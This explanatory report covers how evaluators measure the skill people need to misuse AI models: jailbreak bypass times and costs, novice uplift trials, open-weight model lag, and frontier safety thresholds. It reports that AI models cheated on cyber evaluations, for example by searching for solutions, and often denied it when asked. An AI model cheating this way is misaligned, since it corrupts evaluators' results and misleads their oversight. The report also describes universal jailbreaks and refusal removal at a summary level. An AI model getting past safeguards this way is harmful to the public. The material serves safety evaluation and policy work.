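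To misuse the public version of a model, a person needs the skill to get past its safeguards and the skill to complete the harmful task with its help. Suppose 20% of novices could complete the task with a model that answers everything, but only 5% could get past the public version's safeguards. If the two skills are unrelated, 1% of novices can do both. If everyone who can get past the safeguards can also complete the task, 5% can do both. A test with the safeguards switched off would give a figure of 20%, at least four times too high for the public version.

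Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguarded counterpart, Claude Fable 5, show how much difference safeguards can make. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did far better than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). When Fable 5's filters detect a cyber request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the two score about the same on these tests. An operator who can't get past the filters still gets the older model's help.

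### Which test each decision needs

Evaluators often switch safeguards off because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a model was unable to help or had refused. Active Site did this in its laboratory trial, and Anthropic generally did in its exercises with Claude Mythos 5.1. Their results therefore provide evidence about the use floor but not the bypass floor.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a developer could test two versions of a model, one it has trained to answer every request and one with all the safeguards in place. Which version matters more depends on the decision the tests will inform.

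| Decision | Safeguards during the test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model needs strong safeguards | Off | The developer has to know what the safeguards would be holding back |
| Whether to publish a model's parameters | Off | Anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards |
| How well to guard the parameters against theft | Off | A thief could remove the safeguards too |
| Whether to offer the model to the public online | On, after a test with them off | Users have to get past the safeguards first |

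### How much effort a bypass takes

AISI measures safeguards by how long its specialists take to find a universal bypass, a method that works on a range of harmful requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's. By December 2025 they had found one for every system AISI had tested, so the time taken was a more useful measure than whether a bypass could be found.

Getting past one system's safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time, while a system released six months later took over 7 hours. In the first case, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, but the second required inventing a new method. A novice who is good at searching might manage the first but probably not the second.

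The 40-fold increase comes from two systems, and AISI found much less progress elsewhere. Basic, widely available methods still bypassed the safeguards on some recent systems. Protection also varied by subject, and biology was among the best defended. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives AISI's bypass times as 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Even within one subject, some models answered certain harmful requests without any bypass.

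More capable models weren't reliably better protected. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks protection depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into it.

Results from 2026 show the same unevenness. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including tasks for agents. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

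*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures effort in money. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known methods, ran several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated what an attacker with the toolkit would spend to find a universal bypass, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every subject tested, and $24 to cover cyber alone. Bypassing Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal bypass for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

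These prices are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how much skill an attacker needs. Specialists built the toolkit, and an attacker without it would need a substitute. But some successful bypasses used components that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. Expertise still increased the number of universal bypasses about tenfold for some models. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so the two strongest models may be easier to break than they appear.

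Refusal rates are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber bypasses, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages probably count only the model's own refusals, with separate filters stopping many of the requests that the model would answer. That would explain how GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks despite its lower rate. A refusal rate also doesn't measure how long an attacker would need to find a request that works.

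### What ordinary users encountered

The two studies that recorded novices' experience with safeguards seem to conflict. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, while half of the people with AI in RAND's cyber trial had requests refused.

The biology figure depends on participants mentioning trouble in their written reflections, and Zhang and colleagues never asked about safeguards. People who easily got around a refusal might not have thought it worth reporting. The published percentages also all fit a total of 77 cases, but the study had only 57 participants, so some people were probably counted more than once.

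Using language models to sort the reflections can be unreliable. The models applied a separate label for refusals to 24.7% of the group with AI, but also to 22.1% of the group without AI, which had no chatbot to refuse its requests. The label for difficulty with safeguards applied only to the AI group, so the 89.6% figure can't be checked in the same way.

RAND's figures are more direct, but they mostly show that refusals delayed people. Aguirre and colleagues found that 40% of the people who met refusals needed at least three follow-ups, which is only about one in five of all AI users in the study.

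Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. Many of the biology questions resembled ones a student or laboratory worker might ask, while RAND's participants wanted help breaking into computers, which is easier to recognise as an attack. The biology participants could switch models when one refused, and few used Claude Opus 4, which had stricter protections. Someone can also be refused without finding the safeguards difficult, so the two percentages don't have to add up to 100.

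Stronger protection was possible even then. When Zhang and colleagues ran their long virology exercise without human participants on four models, two refused most or all of the prompts. A novice limited to those two would have had a much harder time.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading answers may deter people better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused knows to try elsewhere. The skill needed would probably rise most for novices, who are less likely to notice that they are being misled. But this approach would also mislead honest users whose requests looked suspicious, which could be dangerous in biology or medicine.

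By 2026, safeguards made little difference on RAND's exercises, since straightforward prompts were enough when Sperisen and colleagues tried publicly available Claude models. Anthropic has since set stricter rules for Fable 5. In its guide to the model's cyber safeguards, Anthropic says it intends to block hacking and exploit development, even for security professionals, until it can better verify who is asking. But a novice whom Fable 5 refuses can still use an older model for tasks as easy as RAND's, so safeguards on the newest model raise the minimum skill needed only for tasks that less protected models can't do.

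### Why expert hours don't give a floor for novices

AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its 7 hours to develop a similar attack. No single multiple of that time would work as an estimate for every novice, because some might need a month and others would never succeed.

Clymer and colleagues propose a more careful way to use the hours. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Specialists try to get the model to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many succeed over time. The developer adds time for the account bans that a real user would face, then compares the total effort with the time the model would save.

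Suppose a harmful project takes a novice 1,000 hours with ordinary tools and 600 hours with a model that cooperates. The safeguards cancel this benefit only if the novice needs at least 400 hours to get past them. If a specialist can get past them in 7 hours, the novice would have to be about 57 times slower than the specialist before the model stopped saving time.

The method depends on the specialists being more capable than novices and trying at least as hard, so that their hours are a cautious estimate of how long a novice would need to find a bypass alone. But if someone publishes a bypass, the novice in the example might copy it in an hour and keep nearly all of the 400 hours saved. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by having the specialists search social media and black markets, as real attackers would.

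Expert hours can therefore greatly understate the work for a novice who has to invent a method, and overstate it for a novice who can copy one. A draft scale that Anthropic proposes for rating cyber bypasses separates these cases by giving one score for how easily an attacker can obtain a method and another for how much skill with AI it takes to use. A published method gets the top score for availability, while one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. A separate score covers how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already do, and is lower if they need expert knowledge to tell good output from bad.

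A published bypass for a hosted model works only until the developer fixes it. OpenAI says it reproduces reported bypasses, fixes them and tests again. It also says it spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 processors searching for universal bypasses of GPT-5.6. In the hypothetical system that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer updates its defences every 24 hours and buys bypasses on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

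How much it helps to fix a bypass quickly depends on the task. Someone trying to produce a virus may need advice for months, so a bypass that lasts a day would leave them without help for most of the project. An agent solved each of RAND's cyber exercises in under an hour, so a day would be enough for a similar attack.

Copying a bypass doesn't guarantee useful answers. AISI warns that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. SecurityWeek, a security news site, reports on a researcher's publicised examples of getting past Fable 5's refusals. Anthropic said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, that the rest contained only general information that was already public, and that its separate filters had kept working. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but a novice who copied the method would have had trouble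 telling whether it had worked.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models remove much of this barrier. Davies reports that they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. According to AISI, users can cheaply remove the refusals trained into an open-weight model and turn off any separate filters. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies already downloaded. One skilled person can also share an altered model, and others then only need to download and run it.

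Some closed models are hardly better protected than open-weight models. AISI took a similar amount of time to attack open-weight models and the less well-defended closed models it tested. But the developer of a closed model can still improve its safeguards, watch for misuse and ban accounts.

An operator with an unprotected open-weight model needs almost no skill in bypassing safeguards to get help with any task the model can do. They still need the skill to use its answers, and have to buy or rent hardware. This limits what safeguards on the best closed models can achieve, since AISI found that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Until an open-weight model catches up, strong safeguards can keep a new capability away from most novices and give defenders time to prepare.

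Developers might be able to make open-weight models safer by leaving certain harmful material out of their training data. Removing a model's refusals can't expose something the model never learned. AISI sees early evidence that this approach can work without damaging useful abilities, but it is still unclear how precisely developers can control what a model doesn't learn.

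## Following the floor across model generations

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that people drafting plans to acquire biological weapons scored 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it. Six months later, it reported a ratio of 1.97 for the newer Claude Opus 4.5 on a different task, reconstructing a virus. Opus 4's ratio on the virus task was 1.82, so uplift rose slightly from one model to the next. Comparing 2.5 with 1.97, which both appear in a review by Vaccaro and colleagues, would wrongly suggest that the newer model helped people less.

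Results can vary even on the same kind of task. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1 for acquisition plans, but its next report gave 1.5 for the same model. The participants may have differed, or the change may be chance, but Anthropic didn't publish the sample sizes that would help tell which.

Two measurements of the expertise floor are comparable if they use the same tasks, count success in the same way, draw operators from the same skill groups, allow the same time and token budget, and apply the same safeguards. If any of these changes along with the model, the difference in results could come from either. But evaluators learn little about a 2026 model by running it in 2024 software, so it isn't sensible to hold everything fixed forever. They can instead vary several conditions deliberately and test the combinations.

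### Crossing the model, the software and the operator

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that studies specify in advance, and where possible vary, the conditions most likely to increase uplift. These conditions include users' familiarity with the model, the scaffold, the computing budget and the chance to learn through repeated use. The smallest design that crosses model, scaffold and operator skill has eight groups, one for each combination of an old or new model, a chatbot or agent, and novice or skilled operators. This table uses invented figures to show the share of each group that completes a task.

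| Operators | Old model, chatbot | Old model, agent | New model, chatbot | New model, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 4% | 10% | 12% | 60% |
| Skilled | 30% | 50% | 55% | 85% |

A study that tested only the old chatbot and the new agent, as RAND's trial and retest did, would find that novices' success rate rose by 56 points, but couldn't explain why. The other two columns show that the new model adds 8 points if people still use a chatbot, and the agent adds 6 points if they still use the old model. The remaining 42 points appear only when the new model runs as an agent, perhaps because the old model couldn't use the tools well.

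The combined effect also appears in the odds of success, which is a useful check because percentages can exaggerate it. Among novices, the new model alone multiplies the odds by about 3.3 and the agent alone by about 2.7. If the two effects simply multiplied, about 27% of novices would succeed with both, but the table shows 60%.

In the table, if the floor is the skill needed for a 50% chance of success, it starts above the skilled group's level. Either improvement alone lowers it to about that level, and both together lower it below the novices' level.

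Crossed designs need many participants. With 40 people in each of the eight groups, the 8-point difference between the two chatbots has a standard error of 6 points, so a trial of 320 people would often miss it. The same trial would rarely miss the 42-point combined effect, which has a standard error of about 11 points.

The old model also has to remain available, and developers can change or withdraw closed models. AISI notes that they can't do this to open-weight models already in use, so an open-weight model is a good fixed reference for a series of trials. But evaluators should run it themselves. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis from around May 2026, warns that outside companies sometimes host these models with faults that subtly reduce performance.

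### Three ways to keep the record current

Righetti's proposal for METR is to check benchmarks against large trials about twice a year, which would let companies test each new model quickly in between. Adding another model to a trial is fairly simple once the participants are in place. For periods when constant evidence is needed, Righetti suggests a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people as new models come out.

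This leaves months in which nobody has tested the newest models with people. Righetti accepts that risk only when a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which rules out open-weight models. Novices' success at standard laboratory work is also weak evidence of whether AI helps a team of experts design something new. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run.

Vaccaro and colleagues would fill the gaps with a regression, a formula that predicts the uplift ratio U from a model's scores on benchmarks BM₁, BM₂ and so on:

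U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + …

The weights β come from past trials and represent how much uplift changes with each score. Evaluators would choose different benchmarks for each danger, such as biology exams for biological risk and exploit-writing tests for cyber risk. They would reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit.

The idea is easy to apply but hard to get started, because so few trials are comparable. The largest set of ratios for a single task in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues covers three models. A formula with a constant and two benchmarks has three unknowns, so it would normally fit three models perfectly whether or not it could predict a fourth. It would also miss any change in scaffolds or in users' skill that didn't show up in the benchmark scores. High scores may not translate into help for users either. In the Active Site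 trial, models that beat experts on written biology tests gave novices no clear advantage on the full laboratory workflow. Spot checks should therefore include some models with low predictions, to catch cases where the formula is wrongly reassuring.

The quickest option is to give new agents tasks that people have already attempted. AISI keeps 70 of its current 96 cyber tasks fixed so that it can compare new models with old ones. Such reruns take days and need no participants, but without a human operator they can't show whether a novice would notice a wrong answer or give up too early.

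Old tasks also become less useful. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, favours comparing how long people take with AI against records of how long engineers took without it. It says this should work for models of 2026 and 2027 but probably not for later ones. The tasks no longer resemble important current work, and AI can already do many of them alone, so they reveal little about what a person and a model can do together.

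*Cyborg evals* suggests comparing people who use the current generation of models with people who use the next. Recruitment is easier because everyone gets AI, but errors build up when evaluators link several such comparisons. Suppose each of four generations multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The estimated total gain is then a factor of about 5, but the margin of error is a factor of 2.25, so the true gain could be from about 2 to 11.

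Of these methods, only trials with people measure the floor directly. Reruns are most useful for deciding which new models need a trial soonest, and the regression may become useful after several more trials on the same tasks.

### What distorts a trend

A test stops measuring progress once models always pass it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but the two newer OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Zero Energy can therefore show little further improvement, though it could still show that a later model was worse than these two.

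When harder tasks replace easy ones, scores from before and after the change can't be compared unless some models attempt both sets. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handles this with a method based on item response theory, which estimates task difficulty and model ability together. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, and a gain of 100 points multiplies them by about 1.8. The same method could place human operators on the scale if enough of them attempted the same tasks.

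Leaked answers make models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may have trained on public test questions or tuned their models to do well on them. Other factors may also explain part of the gap, because the private tests covered somewhat different skills and the hosting faults mentioned above would mostly affect private test scores. Still, a record based only on public tests could show a fall in the floor that real operators wouldn't experience.

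Models can also cheat during the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model checked sometimes broke the rules of the cyber tasks, such as by searching the internet for solutions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more, so evaluators can't correct a trend by subtracting an amount that grows with capability. Evaluators also can't rely on models to report their own cheating, because the models often didn't admit it when asked.

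AISI reviews its transcripts by hand and believes that no cheating has inflated its published results, but it says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found one of its starkest cases by accident, when a model kept trying to cheat on a task that a configuration error had made impossible. Evaluators could deliberately include a few impossible tasks, since any reported success on them would be false.

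People change between trials as well. If novices in 2027 have used AI every day for years, they may get more from any model than novices did in 2025. Evaluators can estimate this effect by giving some participants in the later trial the old model. Suppose 10% of novices succeeded with the old model in 2025. In 2027, 18% succeed with it and 40% succeed with a new one. Of the 30-point rise, about 8 points come from the people and 22 from the model. This works only if the interface also stays the same. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* warns that even a change in the interface could raise or lower uplift.

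As people come to rely on AI, it gets harder to find a control group that will work without it. METR (2026) had this problem when it repeated a trial of how AI affects experienced programmers' speed. The first trial, in early 2025, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The second began in August 2025 and collected data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, which METR randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. But some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

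In the second trial, returning developers took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the trial were the ones likely to benefit most. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. METR's suggestions for a better design include higher pay, shorter experiments and fixed tasks. Novice trials generally use fixed tasks already, but they could still lose the people who depend most on AI.

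Control participants who secretly use AI distort measured uplift in the same direction. If AI raises the success rate from 10% to 30% and a quarter of the control group uses it anyway, the control group will score 15%, and the measured gain will be 15 points instead of 20. If this became more common each year, uplift could appear to shrink while models improved. This error doesn't affect the floor. But if keen AI users refuse to join the trial, the group with AI will be less skilled than it should be and the floor will look too high.

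Progress is also uneven from task to task. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. It gave this figure before publishing the full analysis, so it isn't clear how much of the decline is due to chance. If the true share is 20%, a study with a single task has a one-in-five chance of showing a decline even though most tasks show none. An operator can go back to the older model for any task the older one does better. The floor for a task therefore depends on the best model for it that people can still get, and rises only if developers withdraw or restrict that model.

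### How far open-weight models trail

Operators who can't access a closed model, or can't get past its safeguards, have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. In July 2026, AISI estimated the delay on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The July estimate rests mainly on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It matched the four-months-older Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter tasks and the almost-seven-months-older Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the shorter tasks. It did worse on The Last Ones, scoring below a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been among the best. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few networks.

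Later estimates suggest that the delay has stayed about the same. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with closed models using an index from the research group Epoch AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the gap has "broadly held". Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its parameters in November. The model performed about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June, so people could download a comparable model roughly five months after Mythos 5's release.

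For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average delay of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

| Source | Tests | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| *How far behind are open models*, about May 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models*, about May 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
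| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |

Estimates differ on whether the delay is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed on cyber tasks, while *How far behind are open models* found that it had grown since January 2025 on both public and private tests. Timing may explain some of the difference, because the delay is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows as closed models improve until the next strong open-weight model arrives. With only a few leading releases a year, an estimate can easily move by two or three months.

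For an operator limited to open-weight models, today's floor is roughly the floor that closed models had six months ago. The faster the floor is falling, the more extra skill that operator needs. If it falls by 0.1 points a month on a ten-point skill scale, the operator needs 0.6 points more skill than someone using closed models. If it falls by 0.5 points a month, the difference is 3 points. A steady delay therefore gives more protection while closed models improve quickly, but the floor for open-weight models then falls just as quickly when they catch up.

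An open-weight model can be useful to an attacker without matching the best closed models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, reached an average of step 17 in the 32-step attack The Last Ones, while the best American models averaged 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each, though Epoch AI's own researchers ran the test.

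Low prices make open-weight models even more accessible. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An operator could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although repeated attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

AISI cautions against applying its cyber estimates to other subjects. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* provides a little evidence on biology. It reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind in biology too. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's risky biology or cyber tasks.

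All of these figures compare today's open-weight models with past closed models, so they don't show when an open-weight model will match the best closed models of today. If the delay of 4 to 7 months held, an open-weight model might solve Zero Energy by about the middle of 2027, but the closed models' recent jump could take more or less time to match.

### What a published measurement should state

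Later researchers can repeat a measurement only if the first team describes it fully. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found that AI developers often leave out basic details of their safety tests, and consulted 23 experts to draw up a reporting checklist. The checklist, which covers chemical and biological benchmarks, includes the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs and the results that would have changed the conclusion. Measuring an expertise floor requires more information about the people and the software. Keeping the test materials also helps. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, list shared task libraries and versioned testing software among the solutions researchers are developing.

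Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving those to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing its statement about them. With that exception, a published measurement of the floor should state:

- the threat scenario, the version of each task, and whether the answers have ever been public
- the rule for success, the probability that defines the floor, and whether it applies to one attempt or several
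- how the researchers recruited operators, measured their domain skill and AI-use skill, and trained them
- the exact model version, with dates if it changed during the study
- the scaffold and its version, the tools, and how much expert work the setup took
- the time limit, token budget and cost, and whether results were still improving at the limit
- the active safeguards and the number of refusals
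- the tools available to the control group, and how many of its members used AI anyway
- the number of people, attempts and successes in every group, including people who dropped out, with confidence intervals
- how the researchers looked for cheating, and which results they excluded
- the result for at least one older model under the same conditions

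## Safety thresholds written in terms of operator skill

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger protection. Several biological thresholds are in effect claims about the expertise floor, because they apply once a model lets someone with a basic scientific education produce a weapon. But they define the floor loosely, because they don't specify the probability of success, the time or the budget.

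### Which operators the thresholds cover

The table compares thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

| Threshold | Operator | Help that counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables the novice to create a known threat |
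| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or nobody | Enabling the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production cycle without a person |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Not specified | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Someone who only states a goal, or nobody | Attacking many well-protected critical systems through unknown flaws, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack |
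| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a STEM degree | Significant help to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Replacing one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
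| EU code | Malicious actors in general | Significantly lowering barriers to entry, or significantly increasing the impact of an attack |
| California | Not specified | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon |

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI still used the existing thresholds to classify its Astra model in September. A group of company leaders reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. OpenAI doesn't release a model at the High level until those safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even for a model it doesn't plan to release.

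The 2021 baseline counts the small gains from successive models together, so evaluators don't overlook a large total increase because each step was small. But they can no longer recruit people who use only the tools of 2021, so they have to estimate part of the difference from that baseline.

Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, defines its second operator in more detail, as a well-resourced team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. The team would otherwise need specialists of whom there are perhaps hundreds worldwide. The harm must be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The policy's baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

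Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead publishes its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. For models past the first threshold, it plans to maintain filters, controls on who can get exemptions, a programme that pays people to report bypasses, and security against theft of the model. For models past the second, it plans to extend protections at least this strong to more uses.

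These are Anthropic's plans for itself. The policy also makes more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that the basic protections for chemical and biological weapons apply regardless of what competitors do.

Older evaluations refer to Anthropic's previous levels, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, which the company dropped when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. CBRN-3 covered help for people with basic technical backgrounds. CBRN-4, added in March 2025, covered substantial help for moderately resourced state programmes. The current thresholds no longer include radiological or nuclear weapons, and the second covers any well-resourced team.

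The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework defines operators by their resources instead of their education. Its threshold isn't strictly about skill, because a low-resourced actor could still be a trained virologist working alone. The company runs early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches the threshold. If a model does reach it, the company must review a written case that the risk is acceptable before releasing the model.

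The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories set their own measurable risk levels, with a safety margin, and must not release a model whose risks they find unacceptable. The code also asks for elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could do, and usually for independent evaluators. This comes closer to measuring the minimum skill an attacker needs than most company policies do.

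California's law describes the quality of the help a model gives but not who receives it. It covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Information that someone could find in similar form without AI doesn't count. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

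Cybersecurity fits this approach badly. OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't depend on the operator's skill, which makes sense if an agent can do the work alone. Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold, even though trials and incidents give much clearer evidence of novices succeeding in cyber than in biology. The company restricts cyber help under other rules, and says a separate compliance framework covers its duties under the California and EU rules.

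### How Anthropic classified Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Mythos 5.1 crossed either of its weapons thresholds, CB-1 (known weapons) or CB-2 (novel weapons). Anthropic first tested several versions of the model from different stages of training. Refusals lowered the scores on some tests, so for those it used an earlier version trained to help with any request. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic didn't think this changed the conclusions.

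For CB-1, three automated evaluations tested whether the model could plan how to acquire a virus, answer virology questions that included images, and design DNA that would get past order screening. The company also used its comparison of experts and non-experts on attack scenarios.

Anthropic first decided to treat Mythos 5.1 as meeting CB-1 and apply the protections, although it found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model met it. It did so because the model was generally more capable than earlier ones that the company had already treated as meeting CB-1. It judged the remaining catastrophic risk to be low but not negligible.

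CB-2 required different evidence because the threshold is about replacing rare specialists. Besides the expert exercises, Anthropic used two tasks. One was modelling and designing RNA sequences, with results from 57 skilled people for comparison, and the other was predicting which virus shells would assemble properly. Anthropic also considered the crop-protection exercise that paired biologists with AI experts.

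Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 didn't cross CB-2. The model was modestly more capable than Mythos 5, but its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor, and it made mistakes that took significant expertise to catch. Anthropic still applied the wider biology restrictions it had chosen for Mythos 5. The public got Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with safeguards, while vetted life scientists could apply for the less restricted version.

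Anthropic had been less certain about Mythos 5 itself, calling that CB-2 decision "much less clear" than earlier ones. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such help is therefore not enough to cross CB-2, since the model must also do the job of a scarce specialist.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2 but criticised the evidence. The exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. On the RNA task, the model could use a million tokens, worth about $50, while people had two or three hours. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have underestimated the model's ability.

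The reviewers were most concerned that no outside body seemed to have checked the biological conclusion before release, although outsiders did review other risks. Independent checking matters here because the decision depends on a few people's judgement, and the company making that decision wants to release the model.

### How "cannot rule out" became a trigger

Written tests are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that fails basic virology questions probably can't guide a novice through making a virus, but a novice helped by a model that passes may still fail in the laboratory. Rising scores therefore make it harder to rule out danger but do little to confirm it.

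Scores are now well above that point. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) found that OpenAI's model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The figure excludes questions the model refused, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than the help an ordinary user would get.

From October 2024, Anthropic's older rules required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in 2025, the company could release a model only if the model was far enough away or the stronger safeguards were in place. If Anthropic was uncertain whether a model was far enough away, it therefore needed the stronger safeguards before release, just as it would if it had found the model too close.

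The rule mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections. The model's *System card* (2025) reported that the company couldn't rule out dangerous uplift. That July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. A few weeks later, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's early-warning level for weapons.

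Treating models as High began as an exception but is now normal practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies that treatment to all three models in the family, including the cheapest, in both biology and cybersecurity.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its model Astra, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, staff would have used the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

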